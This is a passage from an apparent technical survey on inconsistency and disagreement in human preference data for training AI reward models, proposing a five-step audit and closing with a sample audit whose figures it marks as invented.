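The evidence comes from two existing datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people chat with 21 language models and score the replies by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded the slider's position as a number but didn't show participants that number, and they acknowledge that such a scale adds some noise to each person's scores. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

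Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats, meaning pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They found these pairs by converting the prompts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent).

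The threshold is 15 points because that is about one standard deviation of a person's score shifts. If those shifts follow a normal curve, about 32 percent will exceed one standard deviation no matter how consistent the annotators are. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the threshold, and the content of the pairs matters more.

In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies. The annotators may have noticed differences in quality between the other replies. In PluriHarms, all 673 observations came from seven pairs of prompts. Three pairs made the same request in different words. The other four differed in ways that should affect the rating, such as whether the prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 or of teenagers. In those four pairs, 106 ratings differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers expected.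 These ratings must be among the 240 "inconsistent" ones, so about 44 percent of the inconsistencies in PluriHarms were people making a sensible distinction. If these are not counted as inconsistent, the rate falls to about 20 percent.

The three equivalent pairs are the better test of consistency. On these, 16.7 percent of ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 24 percent for a pair of requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, where one annotator gave 100 to one request and 0 to the reworded version. It was 5 percent for a harmless pair about the education of bank executives, so people seem to be least consistent on technical requests whose danger is hard to judge.

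### Why the median is higher than the total

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of their own pairs, nearly three times the overall rate of 19.9 percent. The overall rate can be much lower because annotators with more pairs count for more in it than they do in the median. Suppose nine annotators each have two pairs and are inconsistent on one, while a tenth has 80 pairs and is inconsistent on ten. The median annotator's rate is 50 percent, but the overall rate is only 19 percent (19 of 98 pairs).

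The median of 56.4 percent probably comes from a larger pool of PRISM pairs. An appendix lists 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9 percent were inconsistent, a much closer match to the median. The paper also mentions that earlier drafts put the share of PRISM annotators with at least one inconsistent pair at 26.6 percent. That share is 99.4 percent in the larger pool, so the lower figure presumably describes the 683 pairs. If so, the median annotator in the smaller pool had no inconsistent pairs.

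The larger pool probably contains many different replies to the same prompt, because PRISM users scored up to four models' replies to each opening message. Kirk and colleagues wanted users to give different scores to replies that differed in quality. The median therefore doesn't show that a typical annotator contradicts themselves more than half the time.

### What the 44 identical cases show

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs with the same prompt, reply and model. That left 44 cases, with gaps of 15 to 90 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

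The 57 percent share of non-attitudes applies only to these 44 cases, which the researchers selected for large gaps. Estimating how often people contradict themselves in general would also require the number of identical replies that received similar scores, which the researchers don't report.

The classification also depends on a coder's judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about a reply. The coder marked inconsistent scores as non-attitudes mainly when they judged that no one could. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk fell into that category, largely because of how the coder defined it. The researchers acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

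Some of the repeat scores may also have been given at the same time. After the opening message, PRISM showed people two replies from the same model at each turn, and these could be identical. Someone who has to score the same sentence twice may give it different scores because the task seems to require a winner. That can't fully explain the three scores for the greeting, since each later turn had only two replies.

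### Are consistent annotators stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that less consistent annotators are more permissive, and conclude that inconsistency biases harm labels in one direction. They used a separate measure of consistency here. For each theme in PluriHarms, such as self-harm or privacy, they divided the variance of a person's scores by the variance of random sets of that person's scores. A low ratio counts as consistent. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the ratio correlated at −0.65 with a person's average score.

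But this ratio compares scores for different prompts, so an annotator can have a high ratio without contradicting themselves. Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of each prompt at 11 levels of harm, and selected 150 prompts that covered the whole range. An annotator who carefully distinguishes a mild question about self-harm from a dangerous one will have a high variance on that theme, and so will look inconsistent.

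People who rate nearly everything as harmful also have little room to vary, and dividing by each person's own variance only partly corrects for this. Suppose two people rate ten prompts, five of them about self-harm. The strict one gives those five 100 each and the rest 40 to 80, for a ratio of 0. The lenient one gives them 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 and the rest four 0s and a 10, for a ratio of about 0.33. They never rank any two prompts in opposite orders, yet only the strict rater looks perfectly consistent. This ceiling effect could account for part of the reported correlation.

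To see how annotator consistency affected the labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly sampled five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. They state that filtering out the less consistent annotators flipped the label for 18.6 percent of prompts. In the appendix, however, the label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 percent) when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6 percent figure seems to come from adding the two counts, but only the first measures the effect of that filtering.

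The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues aimed to take 64 percent of the prompts from the three middle levels of harm, where a small shift can change the majority. Keeping only the stricter half of any group will also change some labels, whatever made those people strict.

### Do errors average out?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some inconsistencies are systematic, so they won't cancel out when more annotators are added. They also argue against relying on a better statistical model to absorb the noise, because the four kinds of answer need different treatment, which a single noise term can't provide.

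Even random answers pull the measured preference towards 50 percent. Suppose 100 annotators compare two replies. Sixty have a view and favour the first by 48 to 12, while the other 40 guess and split evenly. The total is 68 to 32. The majority is right, but a reward model would learn a 68 percent preference for the first reply, although 80 percent of the annotators with a view prefer it. Recruiting more annotators of the same kind wouldn't change that.

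When many people react to wording in the same way, the average can also shift. In the reactor pair, 91 people rated both versions, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. This gap isn't random noise, so adding annotators would only measure it more precisely. The versions arguably weren't quite equivalent, though, since one mentions ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdowns.

Another objection is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with content and wording. They give no separate figures for the people who passed, but experiments on kidney transplants support their response.

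### Repeating the same moral choice

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing the order of the patients and their features. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people saw six pairs up to 20 times each.

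| Type of pair | Share choosing the more popular patient | How often people gave their own usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial pairs | 99.2 to 99.7% | 99.0 to 99.6% |
| Three controversial pairs | 52.9 to 71.9% | 85.8 to 87.9% |

On the most divisive pair, the group split 53 to 47, yet people gave their own usual answer 86 percent of the time. Someone who answered by flipping a coin 20 times would average about 59 percent, because the measure counts whichever answer they gave more often. Most of the split therefore came from people holding different views. If each person had answered only once, the results would have looked the same as if everyone were guessing.

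Carelessness doesn't explain the changes well. On the same pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds to give an answer that departed from their usual choice, compared with 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual one. They also changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims, as Thurstone would have expected.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who had passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often on pairs with more trade-offs. Models trained on the choices of the least stable participants had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher than those trained on the choices of the most stable participants.

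Some of these changes may be improvements. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's choices in each session and found that many people came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. They might have been getting tired or might have worked out what they really thought, and their choices alone can't show which. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews in which two participants, when asked for their reasons, changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter. A repeat test would count that as inconsistency, even though it came from thinking the question through.

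### Disagreement between steady annotators

Annotators of text can also be consistent with themselves but disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. Agreement between people was much lower. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. But one point is a loose standard for repeat ratings, because it is a quarter of the scale's range. Ghafouri and colleagues would call a shift that large, equivalent to 25 points out of 100, inconsistent.

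Annotators often differ from one another in consistent ways. A case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to individual annotators' stable tendencies. Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted harm ratings significantly better when tailored to individuals, which would be impossible if those people differed only by chance. For such cases, *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) recommends the word "variation", because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right.

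Developers need to repeat questions to tell this variation from individual inconsistency. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes retesting after a delay as the standard method, but notes that it takes time and money and that longer sessions make people more tired and careless.

### Are people's moral choices transitive?

A person can change some answers and still have a ranking. The most direct evidence on moral values is a 2025 study by Regenwetter and colleagues, in which people judged violations of the seven moral principles later used to test language models. According to Wasson and colleagues, the study found that human moral judgments are transitive under suitable probabilistic models. Most people ranked violations of physical care as the worst and those of loyalty as the least bad.

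This fits the kidney results. Someone who follows a ranking 86 percent of the time on every pair easily passes the weak test of transitivity but just misses the 90 percent the strict test requires.

The evidence does not yet show that people are more coherent than models. Researchers must pool repeated trials to estimate a person's choice probabilities, and pooling can make choices look more orderly than they are, as it did for the language models. Wasson and colleagues also cite evidence that the order and wording of questions affect people's moral judgments, and they consider it unsettled whether these effects are larger in models. A fair comparison would give people and models the same pairs, analyse each option order separately and pool the answers in the same way.

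## Auditing preference data before training

A researcher testing a language model can choose the questions, but someone auditing a preference dataset usually has to work with answers other people have already collected. These answers often come in a form that couldn't contain a contradiction, and the annotators who gave them may disagree with one another. The table outlines a five-step audit for such data. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, but carrying out all five steps on one dataset is a proposal.

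| Step | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out which contradictions the data could contain | Tried; requires only counting |
| 2 | Link the responses to values | Tried, with substantial error |
| 3 | Plant a small set of check questions | Repeats tried on a small scale; the full set is a proposal |
| 4 | Compute each person's results before pooling | Tried in studies of moral choice; a proposal for training data |
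| 5 | Decide what to do about the problems | Each remedy tried separately; using an audit to choose one is a proposal |

### Step one: find out what the data can show

Many preference datasets have only one pair of responses for each prompt. These data contain no triads, so finding no loops in them doesn't show that the preferences are consistent. Full rankings and slider scores like those in PRISM don't test consistency either, because each person's answers are transitive by construction.

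Random samples of pairs contain few complete triads. As Pokharel and colleagues point out, if each pair has a probability *p* of being in the data, all three pairs of a triad are present with probability *p*³. When *p* is 40 percent, only 6.4 percent of triads are complete. An auditor can still estimate the coefficient of consistence from those, but there may be few of them. For example, if 1,000 prompts have four responses each and annotators compare 40 percent of the pairs, the 2,400 comparisons will include about 256 complete triads. Collecting the same number of comparisons as closed triads would give 800.

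This table lists the requirements of other checks. The first four rows are based on the work of Ghafouri and colleagues, and the last two follow from the definition of a triad.

| To detect | The dataset needs |
|---|---|
| Answers with no preference behind them | The same item repeated in separate sessions |
| Preferences that depend on wording | Equivalent items in different words |
| Choices based on position | Options in random order, with the order recorded |
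| Different readings of a criterion | Annotator IDs and several items about the same value |
| Loops in one person's choices | All three pairs, answered separately by that person |
| Loops in the majority's choices | All three pairs, each answered by enough people |

Annotator IDs matter because pooling answers can hide who disagrees about what. Suppose half the annotators rank honesty, care, and privacy in that order, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair of values would split 50-50, but the same would happen if half ranked care, honesty, privacy and the rest reversed that, or if everyone guessed. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that researchers can't identify such hidden groups from pairwise choices alone and need rankings of three or more responses.

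Some newer datasets are easier to audit. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset, which has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each. Its median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. This helps an auditor compare annotators, but checking whether each annotator answers consistently still requires asking them the same question more than once.

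### Step two: link responses to values

Preference data records which response someone preferred, but not which value was responsible. The auditor can ask annotators for their reasons, have them rate criteria, or have a language model label the responses.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that OpenAI built to record why people prefer certain responses. About 1,000 participants from 19 countries saw up to 20 prompts each, on subjects such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and then rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. The researchers used language models to remove unusable entries, such as "+1" and a request to be neutral while taking a side, which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

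OpenAI released two versions of the data. CoVal-full keeps conflicting criteria. For a prompt about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another is that it should include Islamic context. Both had positive average ratings. CoVal-core keeps at most four highly rated criteria per prompt and leaves out conflicting ones, so an auditor looking for value conflicts needs CoVal-full.

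To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues combined the ratings into a score for each response. They then had 982 people rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. The response with the higher score won a little over 60 percent of individual comparisons. The scores better predicted the crowd's average ranking, matching the order of about 75 percent of pairs, because individual differences partly cancel out in an average.

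On the original responses, the scores matched the crowd's order for only 61 percent of pairs with CoVal-full and 58 percent with CoVal-core. These lower figures are probably a better guide to how well criteria would explain an existing dataset. In the follow-up study, one of the three responses to each prompt had been rewritten to satisfy the criteria, which may have made the crowd's order easier to predict.

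Auditors also have to assign criteria to values. A CoVal criterion against implying that poorer people are lazy, for example, could fall under fairness or care. Language models can do this labelling cheaply, but their accuracy depends on the label. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), models labelled preference pairs and people checked 500 of the results. The checkers accepted 96.2 percent of the task categories, such as coding, but only 87.4 percent of the judgments about whether a pair had an objective answer.

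Labelling errors can look like contradictions. Suppose annotators always follow the order honesty, care, privacy, but the model labelling the values swaps the two labels in one comparison out of ten. About 9 percent of triples will then look circular, although the annotators were consistent. An auditor should therefore have people check a random sample of the labels, and should look for circular preferences among the responses before looking for them among the values.

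A proposed addition to the audit is to use individual ratings to check whether people's rankings fit their own criteria. If someone gives "stay neutral" a 9 but then ranks a one-sided response first, their criteria may be missing the reason for that choice.

### Step three: plant a small set of checks

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest adding small sets of repeated items, since checking every answer would cost too much. They leave open how many are enough. One possible design uses three triads, each made up of three responses to the same prompt. Every annotator answers each pair four times, mixed in with ordinary work:

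- in its original form
- in a later session, with the responses in the same order
- in a later session, with the order reversed
- in a later session, with the prompt and responses reworded

This takes 12 questions per triad, or 36 in all. The same-order repeat provides a baseline, since position bias is the likely explanation only if people change their answers more often when the options are reversed than when the order stays the same. One triad should have an obvious order, such as a correct answer, a vague one and a false one, because mistakes there suggest carelessness. Someone who didn't write the reworded versions should check that they mean the same as the originals.

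Each annotator judges only nine same-order repeats. If an annotator's true agreement rate is 75 percent, the measured rate has a standard error of about 14 points, which is too imprecise for ranking annotators. With 60 annotators, the standard error for the group falls to about 2 points, or somewhat more because each annotator's answers are correlated. The planted set therefore gives a good estimate of agreement across the dataset, but it can identify only annotators whose rates are extreme.

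*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want assistants to use remembered information, included a small repeat test. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0 percent of the time. The rate was 73.9 percent when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6 percent when they had called it "slightly better". Because of this difference, the researchers tested models only on the strong preferences.

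The percentages correspond to 34 of 46 strong preferences and 17 of 29 slight ones, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Dropping slight preferences also makes a test easier, and in an audit of values it would remove many of the cases where two values are nearly balanced.

### Step four: look at each person before pooling

The Condorcet paradox, in which consistent people produce a majority loop, can also arise with honesty, care and privacy.

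| Annotator's ranking | Honesty or care? | Care or privacy? | Privacy or honesty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, care, privacy | Honesty | Care | Honesty |
| Care, privacy, honesty | Care | Care | Privacy |
| Privacy, honesty, care | Honesty | Privacy | Privacy |
| **Majority** | **Honesty** | **Care** | **Privacy** |

An auditor who pools annotators' choices before checking each person's may blame this loop on careless work. The audit should therefore report each person's loops, repeat rate and order effects alongside the majority's choices. If annotators gave graded judgments, it should also report each person's consistency ratio, though a ratio below 0.1 doesn't rule out a loop.

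*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when there are no ties, a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. The majority preferences in the table do contain a cycle, so no reward model can match them all.

What a reward model learns from such data depends on how often each pair appears. If all pairs appear equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores are equal, as in the earlier example of a loop. If the dataset instead has 300 comparisons of honesty with care and 100 of each of the other two pairs, with the same two-to-one majorities, the best fit ranks honesty first, privacy second and care third. The extra comparisons produce this order, which contradicts the majority on two of the three pairs and which none of the annotators holds.

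*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a stricter test of whether a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the exact choice probabilities. Going around the loop, the logarithms of the odds must add up to zero:

ln(odds of honesty over care) + ln(odds of care over privacy) + ln(odds of privacy over honesty) = 0

In the example, the odds are 2 to 1 for each pair, so the sum is 3 × 0.69, or 2.08. With 100 answers per pair from different people, the standard error is about 0.37, so chance is very unlikely to explain a sum this large. Data can fail this test even without a majority cycle. The earlier example with win rates of 73, 73 and 60 percent has a clear order, but its sum is 1.58. When the test fails, the fitted scores are only an approximation and may reverse some preferences.

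The frequency of majority cycles in real preference data is less certain. Liu, Long and colleagues simulated random mixtures of rankings of three responses and found cycles in about 6 percent of them. They also prove that if people's rankings are drawn independently from a particular family of distributions, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Real annotators may agree with each other more than these random rankings do, and they usually compare only a few responses to each prompt.

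*TASTE* (2026) examines professional designers' preferences among AI-generated graphics. For each of nine criteria, it compares the rate of majority cycles in 80 cases with the 21.1 percent expected from random rankings. All nine rates were at or below that level, although five of the differences could be due to chance. The paper takes these rates, together with a second measure of agreement, as evidence that the designers share a weak common ranking rather than splitting into factions.

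A low cycle rate is weak evidence against factions among annotators. If 60 percent of annotators hold one ranking and 40 percent hold its reverse, the majority preference always matches the larger group's ranking, so no cycle appears. The auditor can find such a split by comparing individual annotators' rankings.

### Step five: choose a remedy

The right remedy depends on what caused the problem. This table adapts advice from Ghafouri and colleagues.

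| Audit result | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A person's answers to the same item vary | Ask again, then give the answers less weight if they still vary |
| A person often fails obvious items | Filter out that person's answers |
| Answers change with the wording, or people read a criterion differently | Fix the question |
| Some groups are over- or underrepresented | Reweight the answers |
| People with steady views disagree | Keep both views and model the disagreement |

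Asking again is a good first remedy because it discards nothing. Fixing the question can also bring large gains. The Skywork researchers measured how different kinds of human annotation improved a reward model's average benchmark score, which started at 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the responses, the score rose by 0.4 points, which could be noise. When they also saw a description of the task and guidelines for judging it, the gain was 1.1 points. The gain was 3.2 points with a full protocol that included search engines and other tools.

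Clearer guidelines can also replace annotators' own priorities. Telling annotators to put accuracy first will make their answers agree, but that agreement reflects the guidelines.

### Filtering out loops

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) filtered judgments made by a language model, Qwen2.5-Max, which compared 14 chatbots' responses to the same questions, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers graphed the results to find groups of responses connected by loops. Within each group, they ranked the responses by number of wins and deleted every judgment that disagreed with the ranking. In a simple loop of three, all the responses have the same number of wins, so the method treats them as tied and deletes all the judgments between them.

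The filter kept about 80 percent of the data. Yu and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge. An average of 50.5 percent of responses were in non-transitive groups when the judge was trained on the filtered data, compared with 64.3 percent when it was trained on all the data. Randomly deleting a fifth of the data made almost no difference, so the improvement came from which data the filter removed. These percentages look high partly because one loop can involve every response to a question, and because two ties and one clear preference also count as non-transitive.

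Agreement with human annotators barely changed, rising from 66.5 to 67.1 percent. With about 2,500 human judgments, such a small gain could be due to chance. The filter clearly made the judge more consistent, but there is little evidence that it made the judge more accurate.

Yu and colleagues also explain how sound judgments can form a loop. Suppose one response is the most rigorous, another the most vivid and a third the richest in detail. If a judge prefers whichever response is better on two of the three qualities, those preferences can form a loop. The same can happen with honesty, care and privacy, so this filter could delete the conflicts that a value audit is meant to find.

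*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses much more data and doesn't look for loops directly. The researchers started with 40 million pairs from public datasets, mostly of text written by language models. People checked a small portion, and the researchers trained a "gold" reward model on the verified labels. In the large automatic stage, one filter kept a pair only if its label agreed with the gold model and with either a second reward model or a group of language models. The final training set had 26 million pairs. For one experimental model, the researchers also added some of the discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

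Liu, Zeng and colleagues present this filter as a way to handle intransitive preferences, which it does indirectly. The gold model gives each response one score, so labels that all agree with it can't form a cycle. The filter would therefore break up a cycle in majority preferences even if each person's own preferences were consistent, just as it would correct a mistake.

The gains were much larger than in *ELSPR*. In tests on an early version of the dataset, reward models averaged 72.2 with the original labels, 79.0 with filtered data and 83.0 with reversed labels added. Filtering without human guidance reached only 74.2. People who checked a sample agreed with 86 percent of the labels the filter kept and 92 percent of those it reversed.

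This is good evidence that the method improves reward models in general, but weaker evidence about how it handles conflicts between values. Nearly three-quarters of the data concerned information seeking or coding, and the researchers classed about 75 percent of pairs as objective. They acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences and that some discarded pairs were not wrong.

### What filtering can remove

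Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer honesty to care, 30 prefer care, and all of them give the same answer when asked again. A filter that deletes labels disagreeing with the majority would leave a dataset in which everyone seems to prefer honesty, while one that deletes only the answers of people who contradict themselves would keep the 70-30 split. An auditor should check whether a filter removes disagreement between annotators or inconsistency within one annotator's answers.

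Ordinary quality control can easily discard real disagreement along with annotator error. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a preference benchmark, removed 15 percent of its samples because annotators reached no consensus. Its explicit written criteria make the removal easier to defend than it would be for a question about honesty and privacy. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studies labels for hateful and offensive posts, notes that with three annotators, a 2-1 split may reflect either a real disagreement or one person's misreading.

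*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model for a minority group using only the group's labels that disagree with a general reward model, which leaves between a third and a half of the data. The Skywork filter would tend to treat these same labels as errors. Disagreement with a reward model isn't enough to tell whether a label is a mistake or a real preference. Repeating the question can help, because a mistake is less likely to recur than a settled preference.

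Filtering by individual consistency can also remove annotators because they were given harder pairs. Suppose two annotators both give their usual answer 99 percent of the time on easy pairs and 86 percent on hard ones, much as in the kidney study, but one receives 10 percent hard pairs and the other 50 percent. Their overall rates will be about 98 and 92 percent, so a 95 percent cutoff would drop the second annotator. Comparing annotators on the same planted questions avoids this. The auditor should also compare the results before and after filtering, because the filter that Ghafouri and colleagues tested changed some harm labels, though probably fewer than the 18.6 percent they report.

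### Reweighting and modelling disagreement

Reweighting keeps all the answers but changes how much each one counts. If a group makes up 20 percent of annotators and 40 percent of the intended users, its members' answers can get a weight of 2 and everyone else's a weight of 0.75. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares models trained on PRISM data from panels chosen by lot with a model trained on the full dataset. For Llama 3.2 1B, one panel-based model scored well above the full-data model (0.267 against −0.127), while another scored about the same (−0.106).

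Weights can also hide a majority cycle. If the first of the three annotators in the table receives 51 percent of the weight, the majority ranking becomes honesty, care, privacy and the cycle disappears, even though the other two annotators still disagree. An auditor should therefore choose weights based on who should be represented, before seeing which ranking the weights produce.

Even when the majority's choices contain no cycle, a Bradley-Terry model can rank two values in the opposite order from the majority, and reweighting can correct this. In the earlier example, honesty won 55 percent of comparisons with care, but the model ranked care higher because care won so often against privacy. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley-Terry training objective can make the scores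 follow pairwise majorities.

Developers can also use a model that represents each response with several numbers instead of a single score. The model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) predicts cyclic preferences almost perfectly in the paper's tests. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a language model to produce responses that do as well as possible against any competing set of responses. If the three replies to the father form a loop with equal majorities, the best strategy is to give each reply a third of the time. This preserves all three views, but the father would get a randomly chosen reply, with a one-in-three chance that it is a lie.

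Nash learning doesn't always protect minority preferences. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties, it settles on a single response whenever a majority prefers that response to each of the others. The model would give only that response even if it won each comparison 51 to 49.

Developers could instead model each annotator's preferences separately. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds that such models are more accurate for annotators who agree with the others. Individual predictions may therefore be least reliable for the minority they are supposed to represent, so an auditor should report accuracy by group.

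### A sample audit

**All the numbers in this table are invented.** The imaginary dataset has 20,000 prompts with one pair of responses each. Sixty annotators also answered the 36 planted questions, which covered two triads about value conflicts and one with an obvious order.

| Check | Invented result | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Complete triads in the main dataset | 0 | At least some are needed to look for loops |
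| Value labels accepted by human checkers | 180 of 200 (90%) | 100% |
| Same answer on repeat, obvious pairs | 175 of 180 (97%) | Near 100% for careful work |
| Same answer on repeat, value pairs | 302 of 360 (84%) | 50% from coin flips |
| Same answer with order reversed, value pairs | 295 of 360 (82%) | 84% on same-order repeats |
| Same answer when reworded, value pairs | 252 of 360 (70%) | 84% on same-order repeats |
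| Circular triads within one person's value choices | 9 of 120 (8%) | 30 from coin flips, about 10 from ordinary slips |
| Majority choices in one value triad | Honesty over care 62%, care over privacy 60%, privacy over honesty 58% | 50%, with a standard error of about 6 points |
| Honesty over care after dropping the 15 least consistent people | 32 of 45 (71%) | 37 of 60 (62%) before |

The main dataset can't show loops, so the evidence about them comes only from the planted questions. The annotators were careful on the obvious pairs, and reversing the order had little effect. The few loops in individual choices don't suggest circular priorities, because someone who follows a fixed ranking but slips on about 9 percent of answers would repeat an answer 84 percent of the time and produce a loop in about 8 percent of triads.

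Wording is the clearest problem, since agreement fell by 14 points when the auditor reworded the questions. The auditor should first compare the two versions to see whether they differ in meaning. If they do, the auditor should correct the planted questions and run them again. If they don't, the annotation instructions may need to explain which details should affect the choice.

The majority's choices form a loop, but each percentage is within two standard errors of a tie. The auditor should ask more people before concluding that the loop is real. With 240 people, the standard errors would be about 3 points, and the same percentages would be hard to attribute to chance. The developer would then have to use a different kind of model or accept that a single-score reward model will contradict at least one majority.

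The last row is a reason not to filter out the least consistent people yet. Ten of these 15 people preferred care to honesty, compared with 13 of the other 45. Dropping them would make the data look more consistent but shift the measured priorities towards honesty. Before filtering, the auditor should ask those 15 people the corrected questions, because the original wording may have been harder for people who put care first.
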